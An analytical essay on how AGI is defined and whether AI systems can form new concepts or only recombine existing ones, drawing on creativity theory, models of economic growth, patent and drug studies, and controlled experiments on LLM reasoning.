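The contrast with children is probably too sharp. In 2012 researchers at Google and Stanford trained a neural network on ten million unlabelled stills from YouTube videos, and one of its units came to respond to cats' faces, though nobody had told the network about cats. Benson-Tilsen could reply that a child needs to see far fewer cats and can do much more with the concept afterwards. That is a good reply, but the difference is then one of efficiency and flexibility, which machines may gradually close.

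Demski agreed that LLMs did worse on novel tasks but thought that recombination might let them achieve a lot. They might eventually reach the "deductive closure" of human knowledge, meaning everything that follows from combining what people already know. They could then add the "inductive closure", the patterns that the evidence suggests but nobody has written down. Demski cited an experiment by Johannes Treutlein and colleagues, who trained LLMs on the inputs and outputs of an unnamed function. The models could sometimes write the function's code, although it was not in the training data.

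A system that did both could look at the areas calculated from thinner and thinner strips of the river field and guess that the answer was one third. It's less clear whether it would also arrive at the general idea of a limit. But Demski imagines it drawing conclusions from each new pattern and then looking for further patterns in those conclusions, and it's hard to say at which step a new concept would have to come from outside this process.

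### What an impressive answer proves

When a person talks sensibly about category theory, an abstract branch of mathematics, we can usually infer that they could also recognize its structures in an unfamiliar problem. *Views on when AGI comes* argues that this inference fails for LLMs. Developers optimize them for tasks that are short, easy to score and well represented in the data, while many signs of deeper understanding take a long time to show and are hard to score.

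Benson-Tilsen also thinks that when an LLM does something impressive, people rightly raise their estimate of its general intelligence but neglect to lower their estimate of how much general intelligence the task requires. Chess is a precedent. In 1979 the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter guessed that any program able to beat every human player would have to be generally intelligent. Deep Blue's victory over Kasparov in 1997 mainly showed that chess requires less general intelligence than Hofstadter had guessed.

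A hypothetical example shows how the two updates fit together. Suppose an observer is 80% sure that a task requires concept formation and 10% sure that a particular system has that ability. Suppose also, for simplicity, that these two possibilities are independent and that the system succeeds unless it lacks an ability the task requires.

| | System has the ability | System lacks it |
|---|---|---|
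| Task requires the ability | 8% | 72% |
| Task doesn't require it | 2% | 18% |

If the system succeeds, the observer can rule out the 72% case, which leaves 28%. The chance that the system has the ability rises from 10% to 36% (10 out of 28), and the chance that the task requires it falls from 80% to 29% (8 out of 28).

Benson-Tilsen is right that both estimates should move, but the same reasoning can make a sceptic impossible to refute. Someone who responds to every success by deciding that the task was easier than it looked will never learn anything about the machine. Choosing the task beforehand avoids this. If the observer had been 99.9% sure that the task required concept formation, success would have raised the chance that the system had it from 10% to 99%.

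### New hypotheses and new explanations

In a January 2025 interview, Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, said that an AGI should be able to come up with its own scientific hypotheses and not only prove existing ones. He has suggested tasks such as inventing the board game Go, which programs can already play at world-champion level, or arriving at relativity with the information Einstein had. His view overlaps with Bennett's "artificial scientist", though Bennett puts more weight on planning experiments and adapting efficiently.

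Producing hypotheses is not hard in itself. In the 1980s the mathematician Siemion Fajtlowicz wrote Graffiti, a program that generated conjectures about networks, and mathematicians published papers on some of these conjectures. Graffiti compared quantities that Fajtlowicz had chosen, so few people would call it an AGI. Hassabis's examples are more demanding because Go is a game worth playing and relativity changed what physicists meant by time. But experts may take years to recognize that an idea is good, so the test works best with ideas whose value is already established.

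In the 2012 essay *Creative Blocks*, the physicist David Deutsch argues that the defining ability of an AGI is creating new explanations, and that extrapolating from past observations can't provide this ability. For decades, every current calendar Deutsch saw showed a year beginning with 19. Extrapolation would have predicted that the next year would also begin with 19, but Deutsch expected the change to 20 because he knew how calendars work.

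The example shows only that very crude extrapolation fails. A program that had learned to count would also have predicted the year 2000, and it might well have learned to count by trying to predict the next number. Deutsch's standard is still useful because an explanation also lets people predict what would happen in cases nobody has observed. A tester could ask a system for such predictions and check them.

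### The Lovelace Test

In 1843 Ada Lovelace wrote that the Analytical Engine, a mechanical computer designed by Charles Babbage, could not originate anything and did only what people knew how to order it to do. Turing discussed her remark in 1950 and asked who could be certain that their own original work was not the growth of a seed planted by teaching.

Selmer Bringsjord, Paul Bello and David Ferrucci turned Lovelace's remark into a test in 2001. A program passes if it can repeatedly produce something and its designers cannot explain how it does so, even with full knowledge of the program. Requiring repetition rules out a hardware fault.

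This test is a better measure of the designers' understanding than of the program's creativity. LLMs make it look much too easy, because their developers know how the training works but usually can't trace how billions of weights produced a particular sentence, even a dull one. If researchers learned to read the weights, the verdict could change even though the program had not. Explaining an idea's origin also doesn't make the idea less original, and relativity would be just as original if we had a full account of what happened in Einstein's brain.

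Riedl (2014), in *The Lovelace 2.0 Test of Artificial Creativity and Intelligence*, drops the requirement that a program's designers be unable to explain its output and sets the program a task instead. An evaluator asks for a type of work, such as a story, that meets certain conditions, such as including a lighthouse, a divorce and a stolen cello. A referee rejects conditions that would be unrealistic for an average person to meet. The program passes if the evaluator is satisfied, and evaluators can compare programs by how many such challenges they meet. The test avoids the Turing test's reliance on deception, as Riedl intended. But a good writer can meet most such requests by combining familiar elements, so the test no longer shows whether anything originated with the machine.

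### The claim that no algorithm can be creative

The most extreme version of this view would make AGI impossible. Mappouras and Rossides (2025), in *On the Computability of Artificial General Intelligence*, present what they describe as a formal proof. The argument runs as follows:

1. An AGI must be able to innovate in some field in a way that unlocks functional capabilities nobody knew about before.
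2. An algorithm can demonstrate only the capabilities already present in it at the start, along with combinations and permutations of them.
3. Every AI model is an algorithm.
4. So no AI model can be truly creative in science, engineering, art, sport or anything else.

The argument depends on what "already present" means. A short program could write out every possible program in order of length, give each one a limited time to sort some lists of numbers, and keep the first that sorts them all. It can't sort a list at the start but can by the end, so it has gained a capability in the ordinary sense of the words.

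Every possible program is a permutation of instructions the computer already had, just as every book is a permutation of letters. Mappouras and Rossides could answer that this makes the sorting program's capability "already present", but by that standard no program could ever count as creative, and the proof would follow almost directly from the choice of words.

This also makes it easy to overlook the hard part of invention, which is finding the right combination in a reasonable time. With 16 basic instructions, there are about 10²⁴ programs of 20 instructions each. Testing them all at a billion per second would take about 38 million years. A system that found the good ones in an afternoon would be doing something remarkable, even though they were all "present" from the beginning.

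The argument seems to rule out creativity in people as well. According to the physical Church–Turing thesis, which *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines* (2024) credits to Deutsch, a computer can in principle simulate any finite physical system. If that includes the brain, an algorithm could do whatever Einstein's brain did, given the same experiences. Either that algorithm would be creative, and the proof is wrong, or Einstein was not creative either. Deutsch concludes from the same thesis that AGI must be possible, so someone can require AGI to produce new explanations and still think machines could do it.

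Mappouras and Rossides recognize that their result bears on the origins of human intelligence. To maintain that people are creative, they would have to say that the brain does something no algorithm can do. *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026) defends the related position that AGI is impossible because mathematics can't adequately model the systems that would produce it. Hassabis takes the opposite view. Walczak's *Demis Hassabis Is Wrong About Computability* quotes him as saying that "nobody's found anything in the universe that's non-computable so far", and objects that the word "computable" obscures a great deal in these debates.

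Hassabis's observation puts the burden of proof on those who think the brain isn't computable, though it doesn't prove them wrong. They would need to identify a non-computable process in the brain and show that new ideas depend on it. Showing that the brain is too complicated to model wouldn't be enough, because a machine might have new ideas without copying the way people have them, just as engineers built aeroplanes without an exact model of a bird.

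### The objection from ordinary people

Most people never invent anything like relativity or Go, so a definition that requires this excludes nearly everybody. A definition that requires everything any person can do is stricter still, because it calls for the combined abilities of all the world's geniuses. Shapira observes in the interview that an AI whose only failing is that it can't invent general relativity ranks above almost every human.

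One reply is to compare AI with humanity instead of with an individual. Byrnes wants a word for machines that could do what our species has done, including settling every continent and walking on the moon. This position is consistent, and useful for people who care about AI's largest effects. But anyone who holds it has to give up the claim that an AGI has the same kind of intelligence as any ordinary person, unless ordinary people have less of the same ability.

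Byrnes and Benson-Tilsen think ordinary people do form new concepts. In Benson-Tilsen's example, a child forms the concept of a chair without being a genius. In the interview, Byrnes says that somebody who packs groceries often enough develops a feel for what should go where, which is a new concept for that person even though nobody would publish it. *A bad definition of AGI* similarly argues that LLMs lack something most people have, but its main example is a model that made a requested change and then, when asked, said the change was a bad idea. That looks more like poor judgement, or too much eagerness to please, than an inability to form concepts.

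The reply about children brings ordinary people back into the definition, but it also lowers the standard for machines. If forming the concept of a chair is enough for people, critics can't fairly disqualify an LLM for failing to discover relativity.

A fairer test would be to give a system months of unfamiliar work and see whether it develops useful ideas of its own and keeps building on them. Shapira suggests that a model might do this if another program took notes on its work and retrained it every few days. Byrnes doubts that current methods can do it in an open-ended way. The two disagree here about what engineers can build, not about whether such a system would be an AGI.

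### Which of the four systems has new ideas

The lookup table could print the theory of relativity in reply to the right question. That would satisfy Hassabis if he looked only at the answer, and the table would also do well on Riedl's test. Byrnes and Benson-Tilsen would not call it an AGI because it never works anything out and every idea in it came from whoever filled it in. The table fails the original Lovelace Test because its designers can explain any answer by pointing to the matching entry.

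These definitions exclude the combiner, which most others accept. The combiner could do much of what Byrnes describes, such as designing a solar cell, raising the money and building the software, because known methods cover these tasks. But it can't produce the new kinds of idea that Byrnes, Benson-Tilsen, Hassabis and Deutsch all require. Mappouras and Rossides hold that no machine can do more than the combiner.

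A system that imitates a typical surveyor fails Hassabis's test because typical surveyors don't discover new physics. It meets the everyday standard only if it also copies how surveyors learn on the job, because they form concepts as ordinary people do when they become familiar with a new kind of terrain.

The learner can pick up a trade from a few examples, but it may not be able to produce new ideas. It fails these definitions if it only masters what its teachers already understand. If it can form the concept of a chair by looking at a few, without anyone pointing it out, it meets the everyday standard. Hassabis would still want to see whether it could develop relativity from the information Einstein had.

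## Whether invention is more than recombination

Definitions that require new ideas exclude a system that can only combine what people already know. Excluding it makes sense only if invention sometimes takes more than combining existing knowledge. If it never does, a system that can combine everything people know can also invent, given enough time.

### Three kinds of creativity

The cognitive scientist Margaret Boden divided creativity into three kinds, and researchers still use her terms, including in experiments on LLMs. Boden (2009), in *Computer Models of Creativity*, describes combining, exploring and transforming:

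- Combining joins familiar ideas in an unfamiliar way. William Harvey did this when he described the heart as a pump.
- Exploring finds new possibilities within an established way of thinking, without changing its rules. A street artist might discover that a familiar sketching style can also capture the hint of a smile.
- Transforming changes the rules, so that people can have ideas the old rules excluded. If all organic molecules are strings of carbon atoms, benzene can't be a ring. Friedrich von Kekulé suggested that it was one, which opened up a new branch of chemistry.

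Boden doesn't treat combining as the lowest of the three kinds of creativity. When Shakespeare describes sleep as knitting up a torn sleeve, he combines two ordinary ideas, and few people could have done it. She also thought combining was the hardest kind for computers. Any program can put two ideas together, but finding a worthwhile pair takes a huge store of knowledge. JAPE, one of the best programs of the time, drew on a network of over 30,000 items and produced jokes such as "What do you call a depressed train? A low-comotive." Pretraining has since given LLMs much of the knowledge that JAPE lacked.

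The line between exploring a set of rules and transforming it is blurry. The computer scientist Alan Bundy used rugby as an example in a comment on Boden's essay for the National Humanities Center, *Can computer models help us to understand human creativity?* (2010). A team that finds a new tactic is exploring the rules. Officials who change the rules to make the game faster or safer are transforming them, but they are also exploring a larger space of possible rules. Boden answers similar arguments by saying that transforming changes the original rules and exploring doesn't. She accepts, though, that even a trivial rule change makes something new possible, so someone has to judge whether a change is fundamental.

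### The case that inventing is combining

The economist Brian Arthur argued in *The Nature of Technology* (2009) that "to invent something is to find it in what previously exists". On this view, every technology consists of parts that are themselves technologies. Gutenberg's printing press, for example, combined movable type, paper, ink, advances in metalworking and a wine press.

Weitzman's *Recombinant Growth* (1998) turned this view into a model of economic growth. In the model, researchers pair existing ideas, and each pair that works becomes a new idea that they can pair with others. Matthew Clancy's essay *Taking a stab at some psychohistory* illustrates the model with 100 initial ideas, which make 100 × 99 ÷ 2 = 4,950 pairs. If 1% of pairs work, the first round adds 49 ideas, and the next round starts with 149. The table continues the calculation, counting only untried pairs and dropping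 fractions.

| Round | Ideas at the start | Untried pairs | New ideas |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 4,950 | 49 |
| 2 | 149 | 6,076 | 60 |
| 3 | 209 | 10,710 | 107 |
| 4 | 316 | 28,034 | 280 |
| 5 | 596 | 127,540 | 1,275 |
| 6 | 1,871 | 1,572,075 | 15,720 |
| 7 | 17,591 | 152,963,460 | 1,529,634 |

Growth is slow for several rounds and then explodes. Testing eventually becomes the bottleneck. If each test costs $1 million, the whole American economy of 2020 could pay for 21 million tests a year, so round seven would take more than seven years. Weitzman concludes that the ultimate limit on growth is people's ability to turn possible ideas into usable ones, because there will always be more possible ideas than anyone can process.

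Koppl, Devereaux and colleagues (2018) use a similar model to explain the Industrial Revolution. In their model, people have combined and modified goods in the same way for at least 200,000 years, which inevitably produces a very long period of slow change followed by a sudden takeoff. The model fits the broad shape of economic history, but so would any other process that builds on its own results, including one in which people occasionally invent entirely new concepts.

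Recombination can in theory sustain progress even if nearly every combination is useless. The economist George Akerlof is said to have asked whether most combinations weren't "like chicken ice cream". Jones (2022), in *Recipes and Economic Growth*, models this by giving every combination a random quality. If quality follows a bell curve with an average of zero and a standard deviation of one, it takes about six tries to beat a quality of 1 and over three million to beat a quality of 5. Improvements therefore get much harder to find, but the number of combinations also grows extremely fast as ingredients are added, since 10 ingredients allow 2¹⁰ = 1,024 recipes and 20 allow over a million. Jones shows that the two effects can balance and produce steady growth.

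### Evidence from patents, drugs and papers

*Invention as a Combinatorial Process* (Youn, Bettencourt and colleagues, 2014) studied American patents from 1790 to 2010. The US Patent Office labels each patent with codes for the technologies that make it new, and the study treated these codes as building blocks and patents as combinations of them. Inventors introduced new combinations and refined old ones at steady rates throughout the period, while the creation of new building blocks slowed considerably.

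Studies of patents disagree about whether new combinations are becoming more common. Jones reports that Akcigit, Kerr and Nicholas found the share of patents with a new combination rose from 50% in the 1800s to over 75% in recent decades. But Clancy (2018), in *Combinations of technology in US patents, 1926–2009*, found that patents have made fewer and fewer new connections since the 1950s, and warns that inventors can exhaust a pool of ideas if nobody adds to it. Some of the disagreement may come from how finely each study divides technology. The Patent Office has about 450 broad classes and over 150,000 narrow ones, and a patent that joins two narrow classes for the first time may not count as a new combination in a study that uses the broad ones.

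Patent codes also can't show where a building block came from, because the Patent Office can only create a code for a technology after someone has invented it.

Small-molecule drugs have natural building blocks called functional groups, the clusters of atoms that largely determine how a molecule behaves. In *Innovation through Recombination*, Teng (2025) found that 79% of new anti-allergy drugs from 1990 to 2010 combined known groups in a new way and 13% introduced a new group. Among the drugs that reached clinical trials, those with a new group raised their companies' share prices more and received more citations from later patents. In Teng's model of the industry, removing recombination reduces growth by 80% in the short run and eventually to zero. Most invention in this field is recombination, but the rare new groups are worth more, partly because chemists can reuse them in other drugs.

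Brian Uzzi and colleagues (2013) treated every pair of journals in a paper's reference list as a combination. Across 17.9 million scientific papers, they compared how often each pair occurred with how often it would by chance. Papers that cited mostly familiar pairs but also a few very unusual ones were the most successful. About 9% of them were among the most cited 5% of papers, nearly twice the normal rate. This is good evidence that a few unusual combinations help a paper succeed, but a reference list doesn't show whether the paper contains a new concept, and Einstein's 1905 paper on special relativity has no reference list.

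### Concepts that weren't there to combine

The blogger Andy Masley thinks AI can obviously create new knowledge. For example, he asked Claude how many restaurant portions of avocado toast would pay for the renovation of Union Station in Washington, and it calculated from published prices that the answer was roughly half a billion, which probably nobody had known before. But he finds it hard to imagine today's kind of model inventing negative numbers if nothing in its training data had hinted at them. On this view, combining existing concepts produces huge amounts of new knowledge but perhaps no radically new concepts.

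Negative numbers are a good test case because subtracting five from three seems impossible to anyone who uses numbers only for counting. Somebody had to decide that this subtraction had an answer, and that the answer was a new kind of number.

The matrix is a similar case. It is a rectangular table of numbers that mathematicians can add to or multiply by other such tables. Chinese mathematicians used tables of numbers to solve sets of equations about two thousand years ago, but the idea of treating a whole table as a single object with its own algebra came from Arthur Cayley in the 1850s. In this algebra, A × B is usually different from B × A, which never happens with ordinary numbers. Physicists found in 1925 that they needed this property for quantum mechanics.

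A reader of Masley's post replied that even negative numbers developed in bits and pieces over a long time. This weakens the idea that new concepts come from nowhere. But many people can invent a concept slowly, and the reply doesn't show that each small step only combined existing ideas.

### Einstein's jump

Zahavy (2026), in *LLMs can't jump*, uses general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity, to argue that LLMs lack something essential to discovery. Zahavy works at Google DeepMind. His starting point is a diagram that Einstein drew in a letter to his friend Maurice Solovine, in which a scientist jumps from experience to a set of axioms and then deduces their consequences. Zahavy argues that neither finding patterns nor deducing conclusions can explain the jump:

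1. Induction, or finding patterns in data, improves a theory by correcting its errors, and Newton's theory of gravity had almost none. Astronomers knew of one anomaly, a slight drift in Mercury's orbit, and blamed it on an undiscovered planet.
2. Deduction works out what follows from axioms, so it can't supply the axioms.
3. Einstein instead imagined an experience. Someone falling from a roof would feel no gravity, while someone in a box accelerating through empty space would see dropped objects "fall" to the floor, just as they do on Earth. He concluded that gravity and acceleration were equivalent.
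4. This is an example of abduction, which means inventing an explanation for a surprising fact. Einstein did it by simulating physical sensations, which an LLM that has only text to work with can't do.

Zahavy concedes that an LLM could plausibly derive general relativity if given Einstein's physical assumptions. It might also have saved Einstein two years. In 1913, he and the mathematician Marcel Grossmann had almost the right equations but rejected them because of a mistaken assumption.

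Zahavy also says that the ARC puzzles require an abductive leap, because a few pairs of grids are too little data for ordinary induction. GPT-6.2 Astra has since solved nearly all of ARC-AGI-2, so by his own standard LLMs can make some such leaps. That leaves his claim that LLMs can't imagine physical experiences well enough to reach new axioms. He thinks AI systems that can act inside realistic simulated worlds might be able to, so his argument is against learning from text alone and leaves open whether a machine could reach new axioms.

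The jump can also be described as a combination. Acceleration and gravity were both old ideas, and physicists had known since Galileo that heavy and light objects fall alike. In Boden's terms, Einstein combined two familiar ideas, and the combination then forced physicists to transform their ideas about space and time. Zahavy could reply that physicists might have tried to equate many other pairs of ideas, and that Einstein's achievement was to pick this one. But then the difficulty was in choosing which existing ideas to combine.

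### How well a system understands the parts

In *Why Greatness Cannot Be Interpolated*, Budd and Scarfe (2026) call rearranging existing ideas "quasi-creativity" at best, but they accept that all creators borrow. In their view, true creativity depends on whether a creator understands how the borrowed ideas developed and can therefore extend them.

Their main evidence comes from Picbreeder, a website that the computer scientist Kenneth Stanley launched in 2007. Users bred pictures by repeatedly choosing their favourite among several variations, and a small neural network drew each picture. One line of pictures ended in a skull, although the users weren't aiming for one. Early on, someone had chosen a symmetrical shape, and its descendants kept the symmetry. In the final network, changing one number could open the skull's mouth and changing another could make an eye wink. Researchers later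 trained the same kind of network to draw the skull directly. It produced an almost identical picture but had no separate controls for the skull's parts.

The experiment shows that two systems can produce the same thing but differ in how easily anyone can build on it. This matters for concept formation because a concept is useful mainly for what people can do with it next. But these were tiny networks that drew pictures, and we can't tell from the skull whether an LLM's concepts have the same defect. Budd and Scarfe also concede that the boundary between exploring and transforming depends partly on the observer, and suggest asking how deeply a system understands its ideas instead.

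### How far combining could go

A system could discover a great deal without new concepts. In the debate with Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, Abram Demski suggested that it might reach the deductive closure of human knowledge (what follows from known facts) and then the inductive closure (which adds patterns inferred from those facts).

People have found valuable things in both. In 1986 the information scientist Don Swanson noticed that some medical papers reported that fish oil makes blood less viscous, while others reported that people with Raynaud's syndrome, a circulation disorder, have unusually viscous blood. Nobody had connected the two findings, and Swanson suggested that fish oil might help these patients. A later clinical trial gave his suggestion some support. Mendeleev's periodic table is an example of the inductive closure. He saw a pattern in the properties of the known elements and used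 it to predict missing elements and their properties.

Demski thinks a system at the deductive closure would answer questions better than any human expert. He expects pretraining alone to stop at roughly the level of the people who wrote the text, but thinks reinforcement learning can go further.

Benson-Tilsen is not convinced that this leads to new concepts. On this view, the LLMs that worked out an unnamed function's code were only labelling ideas they already had. He adds that people rarely write down the false starts that lead to a discovery, so a model trained on the results doesn't learn how to make discoveries. Reinforcement learning partly answers this objection because a model that practises on hard problems makes its own false starts, but only on problems that somebody has set and can check.

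Some discoveries are outside both closures because they depend on facts that nobody knows yet. In 1945 the engineer Percy Spencer stood near a working radar set, noticed that the chocolate bar in his pocket had melted, and went on to invent the microwave oven. A system that had read everything but couldn't do experiments might never have learned what Spencer learned, but the reason would be its lack of a laboratory rather than an inability to invent.

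### What counts as a basic part

Whether negative numbers were already in the deductive closure of what people knew depends on what counts as a basic part. Mathematicians can define them using only counting numbers (including zero), pairs and addition. Each pair (*a*, *b*) stands for *a* minus *b*, so (5, 3) is 2 and (3, 5) is −2. Two pairs (*a*, *b*) and (*c*, *d*) stand for the same number if *a* + *d* = *b* + *c*. For example, (1, 3) is also −2, because 1 + 5 = 3 + 3. To add two numbers, one adds the first members of their pairs together and the second members together. So (3, 5) + (4, 0) = (7, 5), which means that −2 + 4 = 2.

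People who could count and add therefore had all the parts they needed, but they didn't know that this combination was worth making. The same is true of every concept that anybody can explain, because an explanation combines words that people already understand. If the parts are as small as words or letters, all invention is trivially recombination. If the parts are instead all the concepts people have so far, it is just as trivial that some inventions go beyond them, because a new concept can't already be one of the parts.

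The drug data has the same problem, because Teng's 13% depends on treating functional groups as the basic parts. Every functional group is an arrangement of a few kinds of atom, so someone who counted atoms instead would find almost no new parts.

### Whether the length of the search is a better dividing line

A more useful question is how hard it is to find the right combination. Just 266 ideas allow about 10⁸⁰ combinations, far too many to try them all. In *Taking a stab at some psychohistory*, Clancy quotes the mathematician Henri Poincaré, who wrote that to invent is to choose, but that useless combinations never occur to an inventor.

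Keeping useful intermediate results can shorten a search. Suppose a machine consists of 12 parts in a row, and there are 10 types of part. A blind search would cover 10¹², or a trillion, machines. But if the first six parts do something useful by themselves, and so do the last six, an inventor can find each half by searching a million possibilities. The inventor can then add both halves to the stock and try all 144 pairs of the resulting 12 types. The total is about two million possibilities, roughly 500,000 times fewer than in the blind search.

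Arthur and Wolfgang Polak saw this effect in a 2006 simulation. Their program combined simple logic gates at random and kept any circuit that met one of a list of needs. In some runs it eventually built a circuit that adds two eight-digit binary numbers, even though there are about 10¹⁷⁷⁵⁵⁴ possible functions with that many inputs and outputs. When they removed the simpler needs from the list, the complicated circuits didn't appear.

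This suggests judging a new concept by whether it shortens many later searches. The number of avocado toasts in a railway station fails this test, while the limit in calculus passes easily because people who have the concept can find areas, speeds and volumes without starting from scratch each time.

A better measure of invention than the length of the search alone is the number of attempts a solver made compared with the number a blind search would have needed. Edison tried thousands of materials before he found a good filament for his light bulb, which was mostly a matter of persistence. Einstein's thought about the falling man may have come to him in a moment, and he does far better than Edison by this measure.

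The measure still depends on the choice of parts, because a solver with better parts has less searching to do. Testers can reduce this dependence by giving two solvers the same parts and counting each solver's attempts. The results will differ by degree, with no point at which recombination stops and concept formation begins.

This also makes the combiner seem a less natural kind of system. It can combine methods forever without reaching the idea of a limit, even though that idea can be described as a combination of older ones. In Weitzman's model, each successful combination joins the stock of parts. A combiner that worked this way, and could tell which combinations were worth keeping, might well reach the idea of a limit eventually. To remain a mere combiner, a system must either search too poorly to find such ideas or fail to keep and reuse them. Researchers can test real systems for both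 weaknesses.

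## What controlled experiments show about how models reach answers

To find out how a model reached an answer, researchers need to know what it already knew, but nobody can read all of an LLM's training text. Researchers therefore control part of what the model knows. They can change a familiar rule, teach a model made-up material, or train it on two skills separately and then set a problem that needs both. Such experiments can show whether a model finds useful combinations, and whether it then keeps and reuses them as an inventor would.

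### Familiar tasks with altered rules

*Reasoning or Reciting?* (2023), by Wu and colleagues, tested models on familiar tasks with one rule changed, such as addition in base nine. There, "10" means nine, so 25 + 36 is 62. A model that has learned how to carry should add correctly in either base, but one that mostly remembers sums will often give the base-ten answer, 61. According to *A Survey of Reasoning with Foundation Models* (2023), the study used 11 tasks and tested models including GPT-4.

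The models did substantially worse under the altered rules, often even when a separate check showed that they had understood the change. They still did better than chance in most cases. They had evidently learned part of the general method but also relied on having seen the usual version. The drop doesn't prove that they were only reciting, because most people would also make more mistakes in base nine than in base ten.

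*Faith and Fate* (2023), by Dziri and colleagues, reported that language models had trouble with problems that have many linked steps, such as multiplying long numbers. *OMEGA* (2025), by Sun, Hu and colleagues, found similar limits in four reasoning models from early 2025, including DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's o4-mini. It tested them on mathematical problems of increasing complexity, and they got nearly everything right at the easiest levels and almost nothing right at the hardest. On one type of counting problem, they scored zero at the top level even with 32 attempts, although a standard method needs to track only 36 cases.

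When DeepSeek-R1 got a matrix problem wrong, calculation made up about 65% of its working at the easiest level but less than 40% at the hardest, where guesses made up a larger share. The calculations it did were more accurate on the harder problems, so arithmetic slips were not the main cause of its failures. DeepSeek-R1 is now an old model, and GPT-6 Astra has since worked out the rules of unfamiliar ARC-AGI-3 games in fewer moves than people, which it could hardly have done by reciting memorized solutions.

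### Which training documents an answer depends on

In *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024) looked for retrieval more directly, by estimating which training documents had led a model to its answer. An exact measurement would require removing one document, retraining the model and seeing how much less likely the answer became. Doing this for millions of documents would take too much computation, so they used influence functions, which estimate the result mathematically without retraining. A score of 1 means that a document multiplied the probability of the answer by about 2.7.

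Researchers studied two models from the company Cohere, with 7 billion and 35 billion weights, and a sample of five million documents from the models' shared pretraining data. Each model answered 40 factual questions, such as the height of the tallest mountain, and 40 mathematical ones, such as (7 − 4) × 7 or the slope of the line between two points. For each question, the researchers ranked all the documents by their influence on the model's answer and searched the top 500 for the correct answer.

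| Questions with the answer in the top 500 documents | Smaller model | Larger model |
|---|---|---|
| Factual | 55% | 30% |
| Mathematical | 7.4% | 0% |

For 13 of the 20 arithmetic questions, the data did contain steps of the solution, which the researchers found in documents outside the top 500. High-ranking documents often showed the method instead. For every slope question, the larger model's top 100 included code or mathematics for calculating a slope. A document that influenced the answer to one slope question also tended to influence the answers to the others, even when the numbers differed.

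This is good evidence that the models were not retrieving stored answers to the mathematical questions. It is weaker evidence of recombination, because someone who remembers the formula for a slope and puts in new numbers is applying one known method. The tasks were also easy, since the researchers chose types of problem that the models got right at least 80% of the time.

The sample contained only a small part of the pretraining data, so the answers could have depended on rare documents outside it. Ruis and colleagues think this is unlikely for such simple sums, and they are probably right, given how relevant the top documents were.

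Models may copy more when they write something open-ended. In *All That Glitters is Not Novel*, Gupta and Pruthi (2025) asked 13 experts to examine 50 research documents written by LLMs. The experts searched for existing work that resembled the documents, whereas earlier studies had asked experts to judge how novel and feasible such ideas were. They concluded that 12 of the documents (24%) either paraphrased existing work, matching its method step for step, or borrowed significantly from it. None of the 12 acknowledged the original work, and automatic plagiarism detectors failed to catch them.

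The other 38 documents were not necessarily original, because an expert can easily miss a source. But people told to look for similarities tend to find them, and a model could in principle arrive at a known method without copying it. Still, the study shows that expert ratings of novelty are unreliable unless somebody has also searched for the idea in earlier work.

### Working out a rule from scattered examples

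In *Connecting the Dots* (2024), Treutlein and colleagues tested whether an LLM could learn a fact that no single training document contained. They trained GPT-3.5 on the distances between known cities and a city identified only as "City 50337". A typical example gave its distance from Sydney as 16,900 kilometres, which places it on a circle around Sydney. The distance from a second city gives another circle, which crosses the first at two points, and the distance from a third city determines which point is correct.

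The experiment used five mystery cities, with about 5,000 training examples for each. All the known cities were at least 2,000 kilometres away, so the model couldn't identify a mystery city from its neighbours. After training, the researchers asked the model to name City 50337, which was Paris, with no distances in the prompt and no written reasoning allowed. Across the five cities, GPT-3.5 named the right one 56% of the time. It could also use what it had inferred, for example to distinguish the local food from dishes of neighbouring countries.

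A second task, which Abram Demski cited in the debate with Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, used 19 simple functions, such as adding 14 to a number, under meaningless names like "rkadzu". Each basic training example gave one input and one output. After training, GPT-3.5 could write a correct definition of most of the simpler functions and run functions backwards, from output to input. It was much worse at applying one function to the result of another, beating the baseline by only 6%.

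Demski reads these results as a sign that LLMs are slightly creative. He accepts that they learn concepts such as "chair" mostly by copying people, but thinks they can also learn some concepts from examples, and that larger models will do this better. GPT-4 did outperform GPT-3.5 on all four tasks given to both models.

Benson-Tilsen's objection that the models were only labelling ideas they already had is clearly right about the cities, since GPT-3.5's training data included a great deal about Paris, but it is less convincing about the functions. The model also learned functions such as adding 883, which is unlikely to have been a ready-made idea. It could easily form that idea from addition and a number, which makes this an example of recombination.

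Treutlein and colleagues also trained models on a mixture of two functions, such as subtracting one and multiplying by three, without naming either. The models identified the right pair more often than the baseline but did badly. A name seems to help, as Benson-Tilsen would expect, but models can learn something about a hidden rule without one. All the rules used familiar arithmetic, so the experiment couldn't test whether a model would form a concept that its pretraining lacked.

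### How image generators recombine

Researchers can describe recombination more exactly in some image generators. A diffusion model learns to remove noise from pictures, and makes a new picture by starting with pure noise and removing it step by step. In theory, a model that learned this task perfectly could only reproduce its training pictures, but real models produce pictures very different from all of them.

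Kamb and Ganguli (2024), in *An analytic theory of creativity in convolutional diffusion models*, explain the difference by two limits on a common type of network:

- It works out each part of the picture by looking only at the area around it. Different parts can therefore come to resemble different training pictures.
- It applies the same rule everywhere, so a patch from one corner of a training picture can turn up somewhere else.

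The result is a mosaic of patches from many pictures. If a picture had 16 areas and 1,000 patches could go in each, there would be 10⁴⁸ possible mosaics, although far fewer would join up neatly.

With one setting calibrated, Kamb and Ganguli's theory predicts the pictures a trained network will make. On four standard image collections, including handwritten digits and faces, the median r² between predicted and actual pictures was between 0.94 and 0.96, where 1 is a perfect match. These networks are therefore very close to pure combiners, and produce something new only because they fall short of the ideal solution to their training task.

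The theory doesn't carry over directly to LLMs because it covers networks that process only a small area at a time, while an LLM can use any earlier word in its prompt when generating the next one. It does show that novel output alone is poor evidence of new concepts.

### Training on the parts and testing on the whole

Sun and colleagues designed OMEGA to test three kinds of generalization in mathematics, adapted from Boden's three kinds of creativity. Its 40 problem generators let them choose exactly what a model was trained on and what it was then tested on.

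| Kind | Practice problems | Test problem |
|---|---|---|
| Exploratory | Count the rectangles formed by the sides and diagonals of an octagon | Do the same for a twelve-sided polygon |
| Compositional | Find the greatest common factor of two whole numbers; separately, find the roots of a polynomial | Find the greatest common factor of two polynomials |
| Transformative | Count the five-letter words that three c's, two a's and two t's can make | Count the *n*-letter words that *n* − 1 copies each of a, b and c can make |

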